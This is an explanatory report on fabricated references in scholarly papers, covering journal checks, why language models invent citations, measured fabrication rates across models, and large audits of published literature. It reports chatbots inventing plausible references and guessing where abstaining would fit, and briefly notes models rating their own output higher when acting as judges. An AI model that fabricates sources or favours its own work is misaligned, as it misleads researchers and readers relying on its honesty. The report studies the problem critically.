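# Fabricated references and undisclosed AI text in scholarly publishing and peer review

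## How a paper is checked before and after publication

A fabricated reference is an entry in a paper's reference list for a work that does not exist. Scholars occasionally found them long before chatbots, but their number has risen steeply since 2023. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate that about 147,000 entered four large collections of papers in 2025 alone, and they attribute the rise to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Over the same years, authors and peer reviewers have started writing with these programs, often without disclosing it. Both practices strain a publishing system that relies largely on trust. Many people handle a manuscript before it is published, but few of them check whether the works it cites exist.

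### References and the databases that list them

A scientist who writes that night shifts slow people's reactions, but hasn't shown this herself, cites the work that did. The reference gives credit and lets readers check the claim. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) calls citations a trust mechanism because readers assume that the cited work exists and supports the claim, and rarely verify either. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes recommendations that many journals follow, though it has no power to enforce them. Under its *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal*, authors are responsible for the accuracy of their references and should be able to attest that each one supports the statement it accompanies.

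An entry in a reference list usually gives a work's authors, title, journal, year, volume and pages, and often an identifier. The most common identifier is the DOI (digital object identifier), a string of characters that a publisher or preprint server assigns to one work. A web link containing the DOI leads to the work's page. Medical papers often also have a PubMed ID, which is the number of the paper's record in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's free index of biomedical literature.

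Most scholarly publishers register their DOIs with Crossref, a non-profit organisation, and deposit metadata such as each work's title and authors. OpenAlex, a free catalogue, and Semantic Scholar, a search engine from the Allen Institute for AI, combine such records with material from other sources. Google Scholar has the broadest coverage. It crawls the web for scholarly works and also lists some that appear only in other papers' reference lists, so a fabricated reference can get an entry there once a paper containing it is published.

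None of these databases is complete, and all of them contain mistakes. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at a university library in Singapore, points out that Google Scholar sometimes merges two versions of a work, and that software extracting details from a PDF can get them wrong. Even a careful author who copies a reference from a database may therefore copy a wrong year.

### Three kinds of faulty citation

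In this invented example, Marsh and Okafor published "Reaction times of nurses after three night shifts" in 2017, in volume 12 of a journal of occupational health, and found that the nurses reacted more slowly. An author who cites the paper but gives the year as 2018 has made a reference error, because the work exists but the entry is faulty. An author who copies the entry correctly but cites the paper to support the claim "Night shifts cause heart disease" has made a miscitation, because Marsh and Okafor measured only reaction times. An entry for Marsh and Okafor (2019), "Night shifts and medication errors: a randomised trial", volume 14, pages 101–112, is a fabricated reference, because no such paper exists.

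Looking up a reference can settle whether it is fabricated, but no similar lookup can settle whether a paper contains undisclosed AI text. A cited work either exists or does not, as Zhao and colleagues put it, and anyone with access to the journal can check whether the article is at the volume and page given. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), the news team of the journal *Nature* roughly followed the same order each time, checking the link or DOI, then searching the web, then searching the cited journal's archives. Several checks are needed because a reference missing from one database may still be real. After all these checks, the team still could not reach a decision on 13 of the 100 most suspicious papers, in some cases because the papers cited regional journals in languages other than English.

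A lookup can reveal a possible reference error by showing that the entry and the database record disagree, but it does not show which is right. The record may contain the mistake, or it may describe the preprint when the author cited the journal version. A lookup cannot detect a miscitation, because the cited work exists. Someone has to read the work and compare it with the sentence that cites it, and competent readers may still disagree about what a study supports.

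A fabricated reference can be hard to distinguish from a real one with errors. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who looks for fabricated papers, discovered that a dentistry article had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the article called it a corrupted citation that came from a language model's suggestion.

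Researchers and editors define fake references differently, so a count of them means little until one knows which definition it uses. Xu and colleagues count an entry as invalid only if its title cannot be traced. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents (2026)* also treats a real paper with garbled details as a hallucination. The editors of the Chinese journal *Science Technology and Engineering* use a still broader definition. According to 岳 (2026) in *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制*, a news report on Chinese journals' statements against AI-invented sources, their definition of forged references includes real works that an author deliberately cites for what they do not say, and even long lists of works that the author never read.

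### What authors and reviewers use language models for

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by doing this repeatedly. A chatbot is a language model trained further to answer requests. On its own, a chatbot does not consult a library catalogue, although developers can connect it to a search engine.

Authors mostly use these programs to polish their writing. In a *Nature* survey of 5,000 academics, reported in Undark's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* (2026), 28% had used AI to edit their papers, and around 8% had used it to write a first draft, to translate or to summarise other people's articles. AI can considerably help scientists who write in a second language. The survey probably understates present use. In *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, published in November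 2026, the editors of the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) assumed that many, perhaps most, of their authors had used AI for work that included literature searches, data analysis and writing.

*How is AI used in peer review?* (Feetham-Walker, 2025) reports a survey of 348 researchers in which a third said they used AI tools to support their reviewing. Most of the same people said they would be uncomfortable if somebody used AI to assess their own paper.

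Fabricated references can enter a manuscript through simple tasks as well as through searching and drafting. Naddaf and Quill note that an author in a hurry may ask a chatbot only to format the reference list and not realise that it has reworded titles, altered DOIs or added entries.

### From draft to retraction

A manuscript's authors have the first chance to notice a fabricated reference. ICMJE asks them to verify references against PubMed or the original works and to make sure that they are not citing retracted articles. But in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting in entries in BibTeX, a common file format for reference data, without checking them. The corresponding author deals with the journal. ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025) gives ethics approval, trial registration and disclosure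 forms as examples of that person's duties, but does not mention the reference list. On a large team, everyone can easily assume that someone else has checked it.

Many authors next post the manuscript as a preprint on a server such as arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) or SSRN (social science and law). These servers do not peer-review manuscripts. arXiv's moderators use automated screening to help them reject unsuitable manuscripts, but they do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts rejected by arXiv and estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references get past moderation. The rejected manuscripts did contain far more of these references than the accepted ones, probably because fabricated references tend to appear in papers with other faults.

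The authors then submit to a journal or a conference. Staff check that the submission is complete and within scope, often run software that searches for copied text, and pass it to an editor, who may reject it without review (a desk rejection). More journals now check references at this step. Five large publishers, Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley, told *Nature* that they check references during screening and editing, but what this involves differs between journals. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, uses plagiarism software to find references that only partly match published ones, then looks those up by hand. She did not do this before 2025. At the JCI, the AI-powered check that Jackson and colleagues describe examines images, and the journal runs it only on manuscripts that authors have revised or may be asked to revise.

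If the editor thinks a manuscript is promising, they send it to peer reviewers, usually two or three outside experts who judge the methods and conclusions. Reviewers seldom work through the reference list. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 74.5% of all respondents thought peer review was ineffective at catching citation errors. The survey had only 94 valid responses and relied on self-reports, but the work involved in checking references makes the result believable. A typical paper in the field has 30 to 50 references, and the same team needed 16 people and about a month to verify 2,530 suspicious citations by hand, about 160 per person.

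A fabricated reference does not look odd to an expert. Naddaf and Quill reproduce one that names three psychologists who have published together. The invented article is close to their real subject, and the reference gives a real journal and a plausible volume number for the year.

After acceptance, copyeditors correct the language and format, and typesetters produce the final version. They look at every reference, but mainly to check that it is complete and in the house style. Production software commonly matches references against Crossref to add links, and a reference without a match may simply appear without a link. Some papers are public before this stage. At JCI, most authors choose to publish the accepted manuscript immediately.

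Zhao and colleagues tested how well journals' checks work together by tracing 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, where 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. The figure covers only papers that some journal accepted, so it leaves out manuscripts that were rejected over their references and never published. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI offers publishers a checking tool, told Naddaf and Quill that the tool flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in published work, which would mean that publishers stop many of them. Shockman has a commercial interest in the tool, but the two findings are compatible, because journals may well be better at rejecting whole papers than at removing one bad reference from a paper they want to publish.

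After publication, the publisher registers the paper's DOI with Crossref, often with the reference list attached, and the databases add the record. Software links and counts the references, and nobody reads the list. This step still exposed the faulty entry in the dentistry article, because Google Scholar automatically notified Cabanac of a new citation and he did not recognise the cited work as his. A reference with invented authors does not trigger such a notice.

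Readers who find a fault can write to the journal or post on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. The journal may then correct the paper, issue an expression of concern to warn readers during an inquiry, or retract the paper to tell readers not to rely on it. A retracted paper normally stays online under a notice. Cabanac reported the dentistry article on PubPeer in January 2026, and the journal corrected it in March. Publishers disagree about which response a fabricated reference deserves.

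### The common rules and how venues differ

Journals mostly agree that an AI tool cannot be an author. ICMJE reserves authorship for people who contributed substantially to the work, helped to write or revise it, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for its accuracy and integrity. A program cannot meet the last condition. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, adds that a program has no legal standing to declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. The human authors are therefore responsible for everything in the paper, including any reference a chatbot supplied.

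Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, authors must also describe in the cover letter and in the paper how they used AI, and journals may in some circumstances treat failure to disclose as misconduct. In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section to its recommendations, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, under which reviewers and editors should also name the tool they used and its purpose. Few authors disclose AI use. According to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026), researchers at Peking University found an explicit disclosure of AI writing tools in 76 of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, although 70% of journals had clear rules on this.

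Reviewers and editors must keep a submitted manuscript confidential because it is the authors' private property. ICMJE tells them not to upload it to any AI system that cannot assure confidentiality, unless the authors explicitly permit it.

Within this framework, venues set different rules. Elsevier exempts basic checks of spelling, grammar and punctuation from disclosure, according to Zhang (2026) in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*. In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model. On references, Elsevier lets authors explore the literature with AI but leaves it to them to catch fabricated entries. The JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, is stricter. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) announced the network's new policy in August. Authors may not use AI to generate or format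 references, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026). The ban would prevent the errors AI can introduce when reformatting a reference list, if authors obey it, but an editor cannot tell from a finished list whether AI formatted it.

Venues differ most in their rules on AI use in peer review. The JCI bans reviewers from using AI, even on their own computers, because it cannot verify which model they run and wants their own opinion. The machine-learning conference ICML tried two policies side by side in 2026. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) presents them as a response to sharply divided attitudes among researchers. One policy prohibits language models altogether. The other lets reviewers use privacy-compliant models to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to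 ask for the paper's strengths and weaknesses or to write the review. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, set up an experiment in 2026 that offers randomly selected reviewers a language model inside the reviewing system.

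## How a chatbot comes to invent a reference

A chatbot working without a search engine writes a reference the same way it writes any other text, so the reference is accurate only if the chatbot learned the details of that work well enough in training. It usually has for famous papers, but not for most of the literature. When it hasn't, it may invent a work.

### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A DOI consists of many tokens. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one of the more probable tokens, appends it, and repeats the calculation.

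Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a study of night shifts and medication errors. The chatbot is likely to begin the reference with the surname of someone who studies shift work, because such names often appeared near those words in its training text. That surname makes the person's usual co-authors more probable. The authors and topic then narrow down the title, the title narrows down the journal, and the journal and year narrow down the volume. Each step follows a real pattern in the literature, but no step checks whether a paper with all of these details exists.

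If the training text contained a reference many times, one continuation is far more probable than the rest at every step, and the model reproduces the entry. If it contained the reference once or never, the probability is spread across many continuations that would all look right, and the software still picks one.

A model can also answer that it has no reference, which would often be the correct reply for an obscure subject. Better Than Good's *Why AI models hallucinate*, a blog post about an OpenAI paper, explains why models guess instead. Facts that occur only once in the training data are too weak a signal to tell from noise, so a model of any size will get some of them wrong unless it abstains. Later training can discourage abstaining. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on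 average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. UC Irvine's *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?* (2025) quotes Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist at the university, who told *Nature* in September 2025 that OpenAI was taking good but small steps and that GPT still didn't admit ignorance often enough.

The limit on rare facts applies to answers from memory. A chatbot that retrieves a paper's record does not need to have memorised it.

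### Why famous papers come out right

Every paper that cites a work repeats its reference, so a citation count roughly measures how often the reference appeared in a model's training data. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* reports that Niimi (2025) found a log-linear relation between citation count and accuracy, meaning that accuracy rises about as much between 10 and 100 citations as between 100 and 1,000. The finding suggests a memorisation threshold, a number of repetitions beyond which a model can reproduce a reference instead of composing one. It is only a correlation, and much-cited papers also tend to be older and to appear in more databases, but other tests agree with it.

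Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields. The real works they listed were widely cited, with median citation counts between 359 and 1,133 depending on the model. Naser also summarises earlier tests in which fabrication rates varied widely by subject. Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder but 28–29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Mugaanyi and colleagues measured rates above 80% when prompts concerned lower-income countries.

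Naser's repeated prompts provide more direct evidence of memorisation. Of the references that a model gave in at least two runs of the same prompt, 88.9% were real, as were 95.6% of those cited by at least three different models. Memorisation would produce this pattern, because a memorised entry comes back every time, while an invented one depends on which of many similar tokens the software happens to pick. Agreement does not prove that a reference is real, since several models may have trained on the same faulty entry.

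Accuracy also differs between the fields of a single entry. In the studies that *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations* reviews, titles are the most accurate field and DOIs the least, and models often get volume and page numbers wrong. Chelli and colleagues (2024) found that only 16–20% of the DOIs in chatbots' medical references were correct.

A title is easier for a model to reproduce than a DOI, because the words of a title constrain one another and the user's question often supplies half of them. A DOI is largely arbitrary, and many reference lists leave it out. Readers can usually still find a paper from a title with one wrong word, but a single wrong character breaks a DOI. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each token right, it will get a string of eight tokens entirely right only 43% of the time. Volume numbers are easier to guess than page numbers because most journals number their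 volumes by year, whereas an article's subject and authors give no clue to its starting page.

### An invented entry, field by field

Suppose, in the made-up nursing example from the previous section, a chatbot asked about medication errors supplied this fabricated reference: Marsh and Okafor (2019), "Night shifts and medication errors: a randomised trial", volume 14, pages 101–112. Marsh and Okafor's real paper, from 2017, was about reaction times.

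The authors are real and have worked together, and their names appear side by side in the training text because of their 2017 paper. The first half of the title repeats the user's request, and the second half is one of the most common subtitles in medicine. The journal is the one in which the pair published. The volume number is correct for the year, because a journal that reached volume 12 in 2017 reaches volume 14 in 2019. Twelve pages is a normal length for an article, but those pages of the actual volume contain someone else's work. If the entry had a DOI, it would probably begin with the publisher's real prefix and follow the journal's usual pattern, but it would lead either nowhere or to another article.

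Some real cases, such as the invented psychology article that Naddaf and Quill reproduce, are just as coherent. A reader who checks the fields of such a reference one at a time may find nothing wrong. Others are cruder, such as the reference Cabanac found in the dentistry article, which placed a computer scientist's preprint in *Nature*.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations* found two patterns of error when it compared models' entries with the correct records. In some entries the author, title and venue were all wrong, and the entry described a different work from the one requested. In others, only one field was wrong. Generating text one token at a time would explain the first pattern, because a wrong surname at the start changes the probabilities of everything after it. Single-field errors are ordinary reference mistakes that people also make.

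### How an invented entry reaches a manuscript

The most obvious way to get an invented reference is to ask a chatbot for sources. Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University who has led several audits of fabricated references, describes a typical case in CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*. An author writes a statement of fact and then asks for a citation to support it. The author is assuming that a suitable paper exists, which is less likely the more specific the statement is.

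Requests for recent work are especially risky, because new papers have had little time to enter the training data. All ten models Naser tested fabricated a larger share of references when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" ones than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" ones, with an average gap of 19 percentage points. The two underlying rates, 74.1% and 55.0%, are hard to reconcile with Naser's overall rate of 41.7%, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. Xu and colleagues' GhostCite study found the same tendency in computer science. According to ZDNet Korea's report on the study, *AI 에이전트가 학술 논문 망친다…'유령 인용' 81% 늘어*, the fabricated share rose steeply for later publication years and reached 98.75% among references dated 2025.

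A chatbot may also add references when an author asks only for a draft or for help with one. Topaz began his audits after an AI app he was using to polish a paper inserted a fabricated reference, which got through several rounds of review before an editor noticed it. Naser, by contrast, asked the models 3,030 questions without requesting references and received none, and he concludes that asking for references causes the fabrication. The two observations are compatible because Naser's questions stood alone, whereas a manuscript full of citations makes another citation a probable continuation, whether or not the author wants one.

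Citation instructions matter too. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four systems write a total of 36 academic-style documents under looser and stricter citation requirements. The stricter requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references. Under the looser requirements, the systems more often made claims with no support at all. A demand for ten references in a paragraph may therefore produce ten entries whether or not ten suitable papers exist. The study is too small, though, to show how strong the effect is.

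A chatbot can introduce errors even when it reformats a list of real references, because it writes each entry again with the original in view instead of moving it from one style to another as a reference manager does. It mostly copies correctly, since the text in the prompt makes the right token very probable. The risk is greatest where the new style requires something the old entry lacked, such as a DOI or a page range, which the model may fill in from memory. The journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary after Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, had reformatted its reference list.

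A chatbot that searches the web can pick up fabricated references that somebody else made. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, examined a reference to a work by Williamson and Piattoeva that does not exist, although the two have published on related subjects. Papers dated 2019 and 2021 cited it before ChatGPT came out. Google Scholar labels works it knows only from reference lists "[CITATION]", but a person or a chatbot that searches for the title may still take such an entry as confirmation that the work exists.

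A long conversation can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. The Decoder reports that in tests by Fan and colleagues, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from a chatbot's first answer reappeared in later ones. The chatbot receives the whole conversation as input each time, including its own mistakes.

Specialised search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. Tay tested 100 references from tools of this kind and found that they almost never fabricate. They do pass on mistakes from the index they search, and they sometimes cite a real paper for a claim it does not support.

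### What laboratory tests have measured

The most quoted figures come from models that are now obsolete. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and tried to find all 636 works it cited. They found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 were fabricated, as were 18% of those from GPT-4. Early web search only partly solved the problem. In Economist Writing Every Day's *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (2025), at least a third of the references from GPT-4o with web search were not real.

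Later tests without search still found high rates, with large differences between models. Xu and colleagues used 13 models to generate 375,440 references in 40 areas of computer science. The fabricated share was 14% for DeepSeek, 22% for Claude 4, 51% for GPT-5 and 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. Naser tested ten models, most of them small and cheap, and found shares from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini did much better than the older GPT-4o-mini (45.3%), but Haiku 4.5 did worse than the older Haiku 3.5 (48.8%).

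Naser counted a reference as hallucinated if it had no close match in Crossref, OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar, so these are strictly rates of unmatched references. A web search for 75 of the unmatched references found that 8 were real. If the same proportion of all the unmatched references are real, the overall hallucination rate falls from 41.7% to about 37%.

According to The Decoder, Fan and colleagues found that web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of reference errors on research questions from 38.6% to 7%. With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate was 6.4%. Search was less effective at preventing errors in the content attributed to the sources, which still affected 29.5% of cases for Claude and 51.6% for GPT.

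*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations* tested an easier task, giving models the title and first author of a real paper and asking for its full entry. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with search, got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were fully correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, which the study interprets as a sign that the models rely on memory even when they can search. In a follow-up check on AI papers, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 59.7% for those from 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026, although its training data ended before either group appeared. This suggests that search also contributed to the errors, probably because search engines had not yet indexed the newest papers. When the models revised their entries against official records, the share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%, so many of the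 errors came from writing out details that a database could have supplied.

By the summer of 2026, frontier models with search hardly ever invented a work, even in medicine. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a study in which Shin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 review articles on cardiology. They compared all 8,050 references with PubMed and found problems in 11.5% of GPT's, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's. Only 0.6% of these problems were fabrications, or fewer than two in every thousand references. In 77% of the problem cases, the PubMed ID, the most arbitrary part of the entry, was valid but belonged to a different article.

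Given this background, a result from September 2026 is surprising. When Topaz's team at Columbia asked 26 language models for medical references, the models fabricated 55% of them, according to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), which carries the university's press release. Walters and Wilder found the same rate for GPT-3.5 three years earlier.

### The Stanford re-test

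Two months later, a test at Stanford University suggested the opposite. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) checked whether 50 widely cited findings about language models still held. For each finding, they ran the same setup on 20 small and large models, both open-weight and closed, which eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. They then fitted a trend line to the size of the effect by release date.

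They expressed the remaining strength of each effect as a fraction of its strength in the first paper, so 1 means unchanged and 0 means gone. A finding counted as expired if the trend had fallen to a fifth or less by the end of September 2026. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger. Most of the expired ones were failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or overlooking facts in the middle of a long text. The three that grew stronger include models' tendency to rate their own output higher when used as judges. Most findings had expired or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication.

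Earlier findings on how often chatbots fabricate references are out of date. Queen and Zou sent Walters and Wilder's 2023 prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and report that these rarely fabricate citations, though some still do. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, a summary of *Nature*'s report on the work, says that new models invent references almost never or not at all. Turner (2026), in a commentary also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads the Stanford case study as showing that the best current models have fabrication rates at or near zero.

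The direct results for the newest models are stronger evidence than the label "expired" alone. A trend line could reach the threshold for that label, a fifth of 55%, while 11% of references were still fabricated, and individual models may lie well above the line. Two related findings have only weakened. Models still sometimes invent the names of software packages, and they make things up in niche subjects. Both findings fit the explanation that rare facts are the hardest to learn.

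Turner also points out that academic publishing is slow. A paper published in *PLOS One* in April 2026 based its assessment of generative AI's abilities on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. New papers can likewise report high fabrication rates long after the models that produced them have gone out of use.

### How 55% and almost zero can both be right

The Columbia figure pools 26 models, and models differ so much that the choice of models largely determines the average. A pool that includes older and smaller models could easily reach 55% even if its best models did well. For example, the overall rate would be 55% if six models fabricated 1% of their references, the other 20 fabricated 71%, and all 26 supplied the same number. The Stanford result for citations, by contrast, depends on how far the trend has progressed in the newest releases.

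Search may matter as much as age. Fan and colleagues' comparison shows that search can remove most reference errors from the same model. Naser also measured rates of the same order as Columbia's without search, as did Xu and colleagues. The medical subject cannot be the whole explanation, because Shin and colleagues found almost no fabrication in cardiology when three frontier models could search.

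The prompts could widen the gap further. Walters and Wilder asked for short literature reviews on broad topics, which let the model cite famous works. It has no such freedom when asked for evidence on a narrow clinical point. A model could therefore do well in the Stanford test and still invent a reference when a researcher needs one for an unusual claim. Most plausibly, the Columbia average reflects mainly older or smaller models answering from memory. An author using a current frontier model with search should expect a rate much closer to the Stanford result, but this doesn't apply to an author using a cheap model inside a writing app.

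### Why papers can get worse while models improve

The number of fabricated references in the literature depends on how many authors take references from chatbots, how often the chatbots invent them, and how many of the invented ones authors miss. Suppose chatbots supplied the references for 2% of papers in one year and fabricated half of those references, then three years later supplied them for 20% of papers and fabricated a tenth. All else being equal, the later year's papers would contain twice as many fabricated references, even though the fabrication rate had fallen to a fifth of what it was.

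Authors also do not all use the best model. Topaz cautioned, according to UA.News, that the increase since 2023 probably comes from wider use of language models, including older ones. Free versions, university licences and writing apps may provide older or smaller models, and the author may not know which.

Publication adds a delay. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* gives a typical time of 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. A paper published in March 2026 therefore usually went to the journal between late August and early December 2025, and its authors may have collected the references months earlier. Columbia's audit of science and engineering papers, which found a rising rate up to the first quarter of 2026, mostly reflects the chatbots of 2025 and earlier. Any effect of the models of autumn 2026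 will show up in papers published in 2027.

Authors copy references from one another, including the errors. Xu and colleagues found 16 publications that cite a real paper, "AugMix", with the same mistake in its title. Fabricated references can spread the same way, so some would keep spreading even if every chatbot stopped inventing them.

Better models may also weaken the habit of checking, since an author who has looked up fifty references without finding a false one may well stop. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 17.3% of respondents already admitted to citing, without reading, papers that an AI tool had recommended. Even if a chatbot fabricates only one reference in 200, an author who takes 40 from it unchecked has about an 18% chance of citing at least one that does not exist.

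## How many published papers cite works that do not exist

In the first weeks of 2026, at least one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that does not exist, and the true share is probably several times higher. Two research groups have searched millions of papers for fabricated references. Topaz's team at Columbia looked up references by their identifiers. Zhao and colleagues looked them up by title and measured how much the share of titles they could not find had risen since ChatGPT came out. Both groups found that fabricated references rose steeply from mid-2024. But their estimates of the number of fabricated references per paper differ by a factor of about forty on PubMed Central, the only archive both examined.

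### Looking up references by identifier

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a research letter in *The Lancet*, examined 2,471,758 papers covering January 2023 to 18 February 2026. The papers came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, which holds the full text of biomedical articles, whereas PubMed only indexes them. Of the papers' 125.6 million references, the letter checked only the 97.1 million (77%) that had a PubMed ID.

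A program retrieved the record for each reference's identifier and compared it with the entry in the paper. Where the two differed, the program first excluded cases in which it had misread the entry. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then excluded those that looked like differences of format. For instance, one entry gave the title "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID". The real article's title is much longer and spells out "intellectual disabilities", so the team regards the entry as a probable reference error. The program searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference counted as fabricated if none of the four contained it. If one of them did, the work was real and only the identifier was wrong.

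This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Some papers contain several, so the rate of fabricated references is higher than the rate of affected papers. It rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026.

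CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that most of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, while 246 had three or more. The worst case the team describes is a 2025 article on a technique in urological surgery, in which 18 of the 30 references checked did not exist. All 18 fitted the narrow subject and named real urologists. Fabricated references were more common in review articles, which summarise earlier research and often inform clinical guidelines, than in other papers (16.7 against 10.6 per 10,000).

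Three reviewers independently judged 500 entries without knowing the program's verdicts, and they put its precision at 91%. About 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged are therefore probably not fabricated. If these false alarms are spread evenly over the papers, they amount to about 1.5 per 10,000 papers. Removing them would cut the 2023 rate by more than a third but barely change the 2026 rate, so the true rise would be steeper than the reported one. Recall, the share of all fabricated references that the program caught, matters far more, but the reviewers could not estimate it.

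Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, called the findings serious but wanted many more details of the method. She told Retraction Watch, in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), that confidence in an AI-assisted audit depends on how the team designed and validated the system and corrected its errors. The audit also begins in January 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, so it has no earlier period for comparison. The team's next project should provide one, since it will screen up to 12 million medical papers published since 2020.

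### Science, engineering and preprints

After the *Lancet* letter, people kept asking Topaz whether the problem was limited to medicine, so his team repeated the exercise on 500,000 papers in chemistry, physics, materials science, engineering and computer science, published between January 2023 and March 2026. The results appeared in *PNAS* in October 2026. This time the program checked the 21.6 million references that had a DOI. It classified 1,135 of them, in 619 papers, as fabricated, according to the university's press release, which Business News This Week carries. Two experts reviewed a random 400 of the flagged references and confirmed 85.8%.

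The rise is similar to the one in medicine but less steep. One paper in 1,600 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, one in 650 in 2025 and one in 435 in the first quarter of 2026. The team estimates from these rates that about 8,500 of the roughly 7 million papers published in these fields over the period contain at least one.

Twenty-seven of the 619 papers had five or more fabricated references, and together they contained over a third of all those found, an average of at least 14 each. The other 592 papers averaged between one and two. At the time of the audit, journals had retracted only two of the 619 papers. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the medical papers.

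Physics had the highest rate, with 25.6 per 10,000 papers, followed by materials science (18.4), computer science (11.1), engineering (10.3) and chemistry (4.3). It is odd that the rate in computer science was less than half that in physics, since computer scientists took up chatbots early. The reason may be that the program skips references without DOIs. Several of the main machine-learning conferences do not issue DOIs, so a reference to an invented conference paper may well lack one.

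In a July paper in the *Journal of Internal Medicine*, the same team compared journal articles with preprints on medRxiv, a health sciences server. The team found 37.2 fabricated references per 10,000 preprints and 16.4 per 10,000 peer-reviewed articles. The second figure equals the overall rate in the *Lancet* audit (4,046 in 2.47 million papers). Journals may be removing some fabricated references or rejecting the manuscripts that contain them, but the comparison does not show this directly because the two groups contain different papers. If the preprints were more recent on average, that alone would raise their rate.

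### Measuring the excess over baseline

Zhao and colleagues did not need references to have identifiers. They collected 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, mostly from 2020 to 2025. They took a random 10% of PubMed Central's open-access papers and removed the preprints that the archive has begun to include. They also had to drop the 18.2% of references that give no title, which are common in physics.

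They then tried to find each title in three steps:

1. A program searched the combined records of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and retrieved the 20 most similar titles. It accepted a title as a match if it differed by at most three characters, if the longer title began or ended with the shorter one, or if the differences came to no more than a tenth of the two titles' combined length.
2. For references without a match, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) decided whether the entry was meant to be a scholarly work at all, which removed news articles, reports and the like. It also extracted the title afresh, in case the software had mistaken a journal's name for it, and the program searched again.
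3. The remaining 1.54% went to Google Scholar. A reference passed if Google Scholar had the document itself. It also passed if Google Scholar knew the work only from other papers' reference lists, provided that the work had at least three citations or its title turned up in at least three records.

Some of the unmatched references, those that failed all three steps, are real. Even before ChatGPT existed, the search missed regional journals, old books and badly scanned titles. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treat that earlier share as the rate at which their search fails on real works. They attribute any later increase to language models.

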